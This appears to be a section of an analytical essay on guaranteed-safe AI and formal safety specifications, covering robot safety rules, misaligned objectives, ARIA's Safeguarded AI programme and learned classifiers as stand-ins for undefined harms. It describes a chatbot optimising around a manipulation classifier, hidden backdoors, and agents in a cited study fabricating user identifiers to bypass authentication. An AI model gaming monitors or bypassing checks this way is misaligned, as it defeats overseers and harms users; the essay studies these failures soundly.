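The medical agent's world model describes the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. Two patients may have the same physical condition and surroundings, but one may want every possible treatment while the other would rather spend her last three months at home. The model represents them identically, so the agent will recommend the same treatment to both unless someone adds a variable for what they want. The specification also allows the agent to send a patient's diagnosis to her employer.

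The sketch for translating code can preserve a harm the original program already causes. Suppose a council runs an old program that rejects benefit claims from anyone without a fixed address. A translation passes only if it rejects the same people, so one that fixed this would fail. It may be sensible to stop translators from changing policy, but a certificate that the new program is correct then means only that it treats people as the old one did.

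"Legal compliance" in the data-centre sketch may cover more harms to people than anything else in the eight specifications, because the law already forbids many of them. But it covers them only if somebody formalises the law, which is most of the work.

In the climate sketch, neither the specification nor the world model includes people. They appear only in the problem description, which mentions a livable ecosystem. A plan that kept global temperatures steady but ruined one region's harvest could meet the specification.

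Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it can be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone without formally defining what it means for the camera software to recognise a pedestrian. This works because a collision is easy to define without describing how the car avoids it. For the harms to Grace or the dying patient, engineers would still have to define the outcome itself.

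### Where a household robot's rules come from

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, wrote safety rules for simulated household robots in temporal logic and tested whether robots controlled by language models kept to them. The rules fall into two classes:

- *State invariants* forbid a state at all times, with formulas such as $\mathbf{G}(p \rightarrow \neg q)$. Liquid must never be near electronics, for example.
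- *Ordering constraints* say what must follow what, with formulas such as $p \rightarrow \mathbf{F}q$. If the stove is on, the robot must eventually turn it off.

The paper's abstract also names timing constraints, such as a deadline for turning off the stove, but Zhan and colleagues left them out because current simulators do not keep time accurately enough to check them. They generated the rules from general templates and the objects in each scene. For example, an oven and a paper towel in the same kitchen produce a rule about keeping them apart. They restricted both the rules and the predicates to what the simulators can faithfully support, so the vocabulary depended on what someone had already built into the simulator. Adding a rule about Grace's privacy, or about washing a patient in front of visitors, would require a simulator that represents who is present and what they can see and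 hear.

For the hazards it covers, the formal method works better than a language model judge. Claude Opus 4.7 missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs when it judged them, and feedback from the formal checker improved a robot's safety about twice as much as feedback from Claude did. These results are good evidence for writing safety rules in logic when the logic has the vocabulary to express them.

Zhan and colleagues say they study physical safety and that testing five runs per task can detect violations but gives no guarantee. In the results, though, they call the measure just "Safety". GPT-5.5 scored 67.3% on it in the more physically detailed of the two simulators. Gemma-3-27B-it scored highest, at 77.3%, but completed only 30.5% of its tasks. Its score may be high partly because a robot that does less has fewer chances to break a rule. Someone comparing robots by this score could easily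 forget that it covers only physical hazards such as wet phones, candles near paper and metal in the microwave.

### What optimisation does to whatever is left out

An omission matters more when a system has an incentive to disturb what its designers forgot, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that it often does. In the paper's model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better for people, and more of any included attribute raises the robot's score. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase every attribute at once.

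Their example is a recommender system. People care about advertising revenue $A$, the quality of engagement $B$, the diversity of content $C$ and the well-being of the community $D$. Total utility is $A+B+C+D$, and limited attention means that

$$A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2 \le 100.$$

The designers include only revenue and quality because these are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being and then raises revenue and quality together.

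| | $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | The system's score, $A+B$ | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first everybody gains. Later the score keeps rising while total utility falls below where it began.

According to one theorem, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is that if well-being were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed attention to raise revenue and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

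A further theorem gives the condition under which people end up worse off than any level $u$ we care to name, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens for every incomplete objective if and only if, for each $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : s \text{ is feasible and } U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact. Here that means, roughly, that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while people stay at least as well off as $u$. The condition fails if one attribute can always make up for another. Suppose there are only two, total utility is $s_1+s_2$ and the constraint is $s_1+s_2 \le 10$. Then $s_1 = 1{,}000$ and $s_2 = -990$ still give 10, and the loss does no damage overall. If each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, the losses eventually outweigh the gains. So anyone who thinks that no amount of money could make up for an unlimited loss of dignity accepts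 something close to the theorem's condition.

How far this applies outside the model is less certain. NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists relevance to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. Including every attribute may not be enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where a small reward for a useful intermediate step leads a system to stay at that step and never go on to the real goal.

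Dalrymple and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as part of the evidence that a gap between what people specify and what they intend is dangerous. Their answer is that a system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it then has no reason to go on. In the example, the designers could require $A+B \ge 10$ instead of asking for the largest possible $A+B$. The system could then stop midway, where total utility is highest. The theorem about minimums doesn't apply, because raising $A+B$ above 10 doesn't satisfy the specification any better.

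The reply is correct, but the end state also satisfies $A+B \ge 10$, so the ceiling removes a reason for going there without ruling it out. The system may also have aims beyond the specification, because the guaranteed-safe design leaves open how the AI system inside it was produced. A company could train a system to earn as much revenue as it can and use the verifier to reject any plan that breaks the specification. If the specification requires only $B \ge 5$, the system will choose $B = 5$, $A = \sqrt{75} \approx 8.7$ and none of the rest. Total utility is then 13.7, lower than in any row of the table, even though the proof that the system meets its specification is sound. A ceiling in the specification removes the incentive to cause omitted harms only if the system's own objective also has a ceiling.

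### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK agency where Dalrymple worked, has funded work on these designs since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which runs until the end of 2027. According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which check a proof before they let an output through.

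One strand is developing a common mathematical language for expressing and combining more specialised ones, from differential equations to Petri nets. Specifications would be written as claims in probabilistic temporal logic and counterfactual queries. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This makes inaction the baseline, and any baseline excludes some harms. A care robot that ignores a resident's bell all night leaves her no worse off than a robot that does nothing, so its neglect wouldn't count as harm.

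In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI systems that would use the new tools. It decided to build a broader set of tools instead. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway, and ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

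Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He chose this kind of application because there was less time before AI changes society, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and because results come back faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that help people oversee AI systems carrying out long research tasks on their own.

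The May 2026 plan moved the £18 million set aside for training models to the tools. Ammann says the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where she sees urgent need and unusually good prospects. ARIA's stated reasons do not include the difficulty of specifying harms to people.

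The plan's appendix lists 39 possible applications, including compilers, cache memory, water treatment and clinical trials. None is a tutor, a companion or an adviser. A few, such as robots in human environments and patient triage, could involve the harms discussed here. Even if a hospital proved that its triage system gets every urgent patient seen within ten minutes, the system could still announce each patient's complaint to the waiting room.

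Another strand of the programme addresses such choices directly by studying how people affected by a specification can deliberate about acceptable risks, how to combine conflicting preferences, and which institutions could hold the users of these tools to account. Ammann hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". She also observes that as AI systems take over proving, trust comes to depend on the specification and its assumptions, so people need tools that reveal hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

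This is the right place to look for Grace's problem, but the wording of the question matters a good deal. If the hospital asks patients what collision rate they would accept, they will talk about collisions. Grace is more likely to mention her drug if someone asks what worries her about having a robot on the ward.

The programme is also meant to let organisations share certificates, so that a regulator can accept a company's proof or one team can build on another's. But an organisation that receives a certificate does not also get the people who remember which harms they accepted and which they never discussed.

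### Does writing a specification down reveal its gaps?

Researchers on fairness in machine learning met a similar problem earlier. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes several traps for people who define fairness mathematically. In the *framing trap*, the model leaves out part of the system that produces the outcome. Courts in the United States use software that scores defendants' risk, and some of this software comes with a guarantee that its recommendations treat racial groups alike. Suppose the software recommends detaining 30 out of every 100 defendants in each group. Judges follow it, except that they also detain one in ten of the black defendants whom it recommended releasing. They detain 37 out of 100 black defendants and 30 out of 100 white ones, although the guarantee about the software's recommendations still holds.

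A designer can fix this omission by adding the judges to the world model. The *formalism trap* is harder to escape because it concerns the meaning of "fairness". Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that mathematical definitions leave out all three properties.

They seem only partly right about procedure. In their example, an employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. A definition based on outcomes can't separate the two cases. But the guaranteed-safe design allows counterfactual queries, which can often separate them by testing whether the employer would have fired her had her race been different.

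Context is more difficult because which distinctions between people are wrongful depends on a society's history and culture. The model would need a variable for social meaning, like the one for what a bib means in a care home. On contestability, Selbst and colleagues hold that communities should be able to keep arguing about what fairness requires, and that fixing a definition in code favors one side of that argument. Mathematics can show that two definitions conflict, but not which one to choose.

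In a related argument, critics of guaranteed-safe AI say that to prove a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone, a world model would have to include who will read it and where they will repeat it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context. Defenders of the approach reply that a model doesn't need to be complete, only cautious enough to allow for everything that might happen. This is a good answer for a power grid, but almost no chatbot could be proved safe under a model that allows for every possible reaction to what it says. Some defenders accept that natural language is too open-ended for a formal safety specification, so the two sides disagree less about manipulation and most epistemic harms than their general statements suggest. A guarantee for a power grid would still be worth having, as long as people don't assume it also covers chatbots.

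Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that this difficulty isn't peculiar to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the system should optimise. A system trained on people's ratings can neglect Grace's privacy just as much, and it has no formula to inspect. Regulators and the public can see and dispute the assumptions in a written specification, which they can't do if developers keep the training procedure secret or nobody can interpret it.

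This argument is strong about what a specification contains but weaker about what it omits, because readers have to spot the omissions themselves. Grace might well notice that a two-clause formula doesn't mention speech, but she would be much less likely to notice it in a document with ten thousand clauses. AI systems could help, and the paper suggests using them to propose new specifications and to find cases on which two candidates disagree. But two specifications written over the same variables will never disagree about Grace, so the useful suggestion would be a new variable.

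Reusing a specification may spread its gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues claim as an advantage that a satisfactory specification takes a lot of work to write once but much less to apply to each new system. Selbst and colleagues warn of a *portability trap*, in which a tool designed for one setting misleads or does damage in another, and they note that concerns about fairness can differ even between court districts. If fifty hospitals adopt the ward robot's specification, which doesn't address reading drug names aloud, they all adopt that gap, including a clinic where every patient has HIV.

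Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that, to make the guarantees more reliable, operators could deploy a system for a limited period and then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period also makes verification easier. The time limit would suit a contested concept too, because people could revise the specification before each new verification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that people can do better if they can update an incomplete objective as they go. For the ward robot, a certificate that expired after three months would give the hospital a date by which to ask patients how the robot had treated them, but if nobody asks Grace, the new proof will again cover only doses and collisions.

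## Learned classifiers and human judges as substitutes for missing definitions

A hospital that did ask Grace could forbid its robot to name a patient's drug aloud, because "names a drug" is easy to define. "Manipulative" and "humiliating" are much harder to define. The main proposal for such words is to keep the logic and use a trained model to determine when they apply. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at level 4 of their scale, where neural networks link some of the words in a logical formula to states of the world.

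Suppose a gym that wants to keep its members uses a chatbot to handle cancellations. People label 50,000 of the chatbot's messages as manipulative or not, and engineers train a classifier on these labels. Let $C$ mean "the classifier flags this message" and $M$ mean "this message is manipulative". The specification is $\mathbf{G}\neg C$.

### What the verifier proves

The members want $\mathbf{G}\neg M$, and the verifier proves $\mathbf{G}\neg C$. Getting from one to the other takes a further premise:

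$$\mathbf{G}\neg C\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(M \rightarrow C)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathbf{G}\neg M$$

The premise $\mathbf{G}(M \rightarrow C)$ means that the classifier flags every manipulative message the chatbot sends. Nobody can prove this, because a proof would need a definition of $M$, and the engineers trained the classifier because they had none. They can only estimate from samples how often the classifier misses a manipulative message.

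The part the verifier proves can be almost trivial. If the gym installs a filter that withholds every flagged message, the proof takes a few lines, whatever the chatbot writes. The proof would be even easier with a classifier that never flagged anything, like the dignity variable that no action could change. A successful proof therefore doesn't show how good the classifier is. The filter may still spare many members a manipulative message, but the proof guarantees only that flagged messages are withheld.

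### One miss in a thousand

Suppose one in 50 of the chatbot's messages is manipulative and the classifier catches 95% of those. Then about one message in 1,000 is manipulative and gets through. If the misses are independent, the probability that 1,000 messages include at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

To bring this down to 1%, the gym would need a rate of about one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, people would have to read about 300,000 messages that passed the filter, judge every one correctly, and find no manipulation. Even then they could miss a deliberate flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone can build a model with a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

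The classifier's misses may also be concentrated in one group. If it is bad at detecting manipulation in Welsh, Welsh speakers receive many undetected manipulative messages while most members receive none.

Independence fails more seriously when manipulation helps the chatbot reach its goal. Suppose it now drafts 1,000 replies to each member, discards the flagged ones and sends whichever is most likely to keep her as a member. If undetected manipulative drafts work better than any honest draft, the chatbot sends a manipulative one whenever the batch contains one, which is 63% of the time. The share of received messages that are manipulative therefore rises from 0.1% to 63%, even though the classifier's error rate on drafts hasn't changed.

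This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the system is good at optimising. A chatbot that learns from its results doesn't need the thousand drafts, because once it has found a phrase that works and passes the filter, it can use it on everybody.

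If a second classifier also misses 5% of manipulative drafts, and its misses are independent of the first's, the two together miss 0.25% of manipulative drafts, or one in 20,000 of all drafts. A chatbot choosing among 1,000 drafts would still send a manipulative message about 5% of the time. Two classifiers trained on the same labels probably share blind spots, which would raise that figure.

Agents can also get around a check during a single task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out customers' transactions. A safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks without a mistake or a violation. The agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after being blocked. This single study needs replication and didn't test for manipulation, but it gives reason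 to doubt that a system's next attempt is independent of its last.

### A missing word and a missing comparison

Suppose the chatbot answers each request to cancel with either the cancellation form or the sentence "Your Tuesday class will miss you". One version picks at random. Another sends the sentence to members who have mentioned living alone and the form to everyone else.

A classifier that reads one message at a time labels the sentence the same way in both versions. Reading whole conversations wouldn't help, even if the classifier made no mistakes, because "the classifier never fires" is a property of single traces. If the random version passes, the targeting one does too, as with the companion system that made offers only to grieving users.

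A trained classifier can take the place of a definition that nobody knows how to write. But when a harm is defined by comparing two conversations, either the logic has to express the comparison or the classifier has to take both conversations as input. Pandey and colleagues tested language models as judges and found that they did far better when given two runs side by side.

Learned predicates may be most useful *inside* such comparisons. The rule that the city's water assistant must respond in the same way to the same report has little effect if "the same" means word for word, because two residents hardly ever write identical reports. Engineers could train a classifier $S$ to decide whether two reports make the same complaint, and write

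$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\ S(\pi,\pi') \rightarrow \mathbf{G}(s_\pi \leftrightarrow s_{\pi'})$$

where $s$ is again "the assistant sends an inspector". Anyone can check the classifier's verdict by reading the two reports. It could still fail the people who most need the rule. If it treats reports written in dialect as vaguer than the others, they never count as the same complaint, and the rule doesn't protect the people who wrote them.

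A classifier of actions may have nothing to detect in cases of domination. The guardian could lock Frank in but never touches his door, so the classifier would never flag the guardian's actions. A formula about the guardian's abilities covers this case without any learning.

### Asking a panel

Level 1 of the scale uses a pool of human judges. If a chatbot sends a million messages a day and five judges each spend 30 seconds on every message, the pool needs over 5,000 people working eight-hour days. A real panel can therefore judge only samples or high-stakes cases. For high-stakes cases, a verifier can prove that the chatbot sends no message until three of the five judges have approved it. The proof guarantees that this procedure is followed, but the protection it provides depends on how well the judges judge.

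Dalrymple and colleagues also allow predicates about how a group of wise people *would* judge an outcome. The verifier needs a model to predict that hypothetical verdict before it can prove anything about it, and this model is another learned predicate. The definition still helps because it provides a standard for checking the classifier. $M$ could mean "twelve members, given the whole conversation and a day to discuss it, would call the message manipulative". The gym can then convene twelve members, have them judge 200 messages, and count the classifier's mistakes.

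The panel's verdict can depend on the question. Suppose three judges agree that a message is manipulative if it is both covert and harmful.

| | Covert? | Harmful? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ama | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cho | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The panel clears the message if the gym asks for a verdict, but condemns it if the gym asks about covertness and harm separately and applies the definition to the majority's answers.

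Panels of human judges seem most useful for identifying harms to dignity. People can usually tell that tying a bib on a retired judge who eats tidily is humiliating, even if they can't define the word. But a panel that reads only transcripts won't know about the bib. A system that benefits from the panel's approval may also get it by persuading its members, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuade people better than champion debaters do.

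Another design relies on what one person wants instead of a written definition. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and an AI system play a game in which both get the same reward but only the person knows what earns it, so the system has to learn from her. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that such a system benefits her. The proof would need an assumption about how her behaviour reflects what she wants. Under a simple assumption, a member who keeps her gym membership because the chatbot made her feel guilty looks like a member who wants to keep it.

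### Principles in plain language

At level 2, people write principles in ordinary language and an AI system interprets them. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic. Its constitution has 58 principles, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. The survey criticises these principles for having no formal semantics, meaning that nothing fixes exactly which behaviour satisfies them. Two principles may conflict, and the model can't prove or disprove that it complies with any of them.

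*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system instructed to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to her. The instruction allows all three. Adding "but be safe" after something has gone wrong may make the system refuse to give any medical advice. A public consultation produced the principle that the AI should be fun, which is even harder to apply.

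A verifier could prove that a model given the principles approved every message. The model is still a learned predicate, with the principles as an extra input, and its verdict can still be wrong about whether a message is harmful. The survey adds that a model that produces unsafe plans can also justify them when it criticises its own work.

Plain language has an advantage over a classifier trained on labels because it can mention any of the four kinds of harm, and people who have never seen a formula can read it and object. If members complain that the chatbot plays on their loneliness, the gym can add a sentence about that the same day. Edelman and colleagues point out that law is also written in words, but it comes with precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to roles. A list of principles has none of these unless somebody sets them up.

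### Translating sentences into logic

Language models can also translate a sentence into a formula, which a verifier then checks as usual. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from software projects and judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%.

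*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports much lower figures from a test set of about 22,000 requirements. The paper's own system wrote a well-formed formula 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its answers were equivalent to the reference formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested, reached 15.4% equivalence. The general-purpose models were older than those Newcomb and Ochoa tested, and the marking was stricter. A program accepted only logically equivalent formulas, whereas Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that fitted the requirement's meaning. Their sample of fifteen requirements is also too small to support a general claim about accuracy.

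The worst results in Newcomb and Ochoa's test came from rules about exceptions and roles, which matter a good deal for harms to people. One requirement permitted a manual override except under two conditions, and the models got it right 17% of the time. A typical wrong answer was

$$\mathbf{G}\big((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}p\big)$$

where $a$ means that an automatic mode is on, $e$ and $h$ are the exceptions and $p$ means that the override is permitted. When $e$ is true, the left side is false, so the whole formula is true whether or not the override is permitted. If a hospital's rule were "the robot may name a patient's drug, except when visitors are present", the same mistake would let the robot name it in front of them. Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. The models got this right 27% of the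 time, often because they covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. Quansah and Bonnah's program rejects formulas that are badly formed, contradictory or always true, which removed 28.4% of the wrong answers. It misses errors such as writing $(p\,\mathbf{U}\,q) \rightarrow r$ instead of $p\,\mathbf{U}\,(q \rightarrow r)$. Quansah and Bonnah acknowledge that the program cannot confirm that a formula matches the intended meaning.

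*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers translation into alternating-time temporal logic, which could express the guardian's power over Frank's door. Two good translations may use different names for the same agents and propositions, so a language model judges every answer that isn't identical to the reference. The reported accuracy therefore also depends on a learned judge.

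Even a perfect translator can't add a harm that the sentence leaves out. If the hospital's sentence covers only doses and collisions, so will the formula. "Never manipulate a member" translates correctly to $\mathbf{G}\neg m$, but $m$ still needs a meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, people supply a description of every proposition beforehand. A translator can also lose part of what the sentence says. "Treat members who live alone like everyone else" compares conversations, which linear temporal logic can't do, so a translator restricted to that logic has to replace it with a different rule.

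### Thick models of value

Some researchers want a representation with more structure than a list of principles and more content than a score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that we infer a concept like helpfulness rather than observe it in a situation. We judge whether an action helped somebody by estimating what she was trying to do and asking whether the action brought her closer to it. They propose modelling human decisions in three stages. First, separate procedures evaluate the options under each concept, such as honesty or kindness. Next, the results are weighed against each other as far as possible, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person chooses.

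They offer this as a description of people, not a design for AI systems, but it suggests a better place for learned components. For the gym, "helpful" could be a probabilistic program in which a trained model guesses what a member wants and a written rule checks whether the reply brought her closer to it. The engineers could test the guess by asking her, and a verifier could prove properties of the rule. Leaving some options unranked would also avoid putting everything on a single scale, where a better pension made up for a lie.

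Edelman and colleagues call such representations *thick models of value*. These restrict what can count as a value, as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without choosing anyone's values for them. In one method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would attend to in choosing their words, because asking them to rank answers would divide them and asking for principles would produce slogans. The restrictions aren't entirely neutral, since one version excludes "acquiring wealth" as merely a means to other things.

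Thick models could help most when a system changes what a person wants. On one account Edelman and colleagues discuss, a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. In the earlier example, a woman no longer wants to see her friends after a year with an AI companion. If she has realised that they bullied her, her new preference corrects a mistake. But it is hard to say what mistake it corrects if the companion was simply less effort. A ranking of her preferences would look the same in both cases. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", so it is too early to say what a verifier could prove with it.

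### Who decides about one sentence

Some members may well find "Your Tuesday class will miss you" friendly, while others feel that the gym is using their loneliness. Different people make the decision under each method.

| Method | Harms it helps with most | What a proof can cover | Who decides about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predicate | Manipulation and insults that show in the text, and unequal treatment if it compares reports | The classifier never fires | The people who labelled the examples and the engineers who set the threshold |
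| Panel | Dignity | The panel approved each case it saw | The panel, and whoever chose its members and its question |
| Plain-language principles | All four, loosely | A model approved each message | The authors, and then the model that interprets them |
| Translation into logic | Any harm that the sentence already defines | The system satisfies the formula | Whoever wrote the sentence and checked the formula |
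| Thick model of value | Manipulation and relational harm, when a person's wants change | Too early to say | The people it interviews, within a structure that researchers chose |

The threshold is easy to overlook. If 40% of the labellers call the sentence manipulative, a well-calibrated classifier gives it a score of 0.4. The sentence passes if the engineers set the threshold at 0.5 and fails at 0.3. They can change the threshold without telling the members, and the verifier will find a proof either way.

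Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate them. If the gym's members took part, they might agree that a chatbot for cancellations has no business commenting on anyone's decision to leave. With $k$ for "a member asks to cancel" and $f$ for "the chatbot sends the form and nothing else", the rule is

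$$\mathbf{G}(k \rightarrow \mathbf{X}f)$$

This works without a classifier, and without anyone settling whether the sentence is manipulative, because the chatbot's job is so narrow. A companion or a tutor is supposed to comment on people's decisions, so its users would still have to agree on which comments are manipulative.
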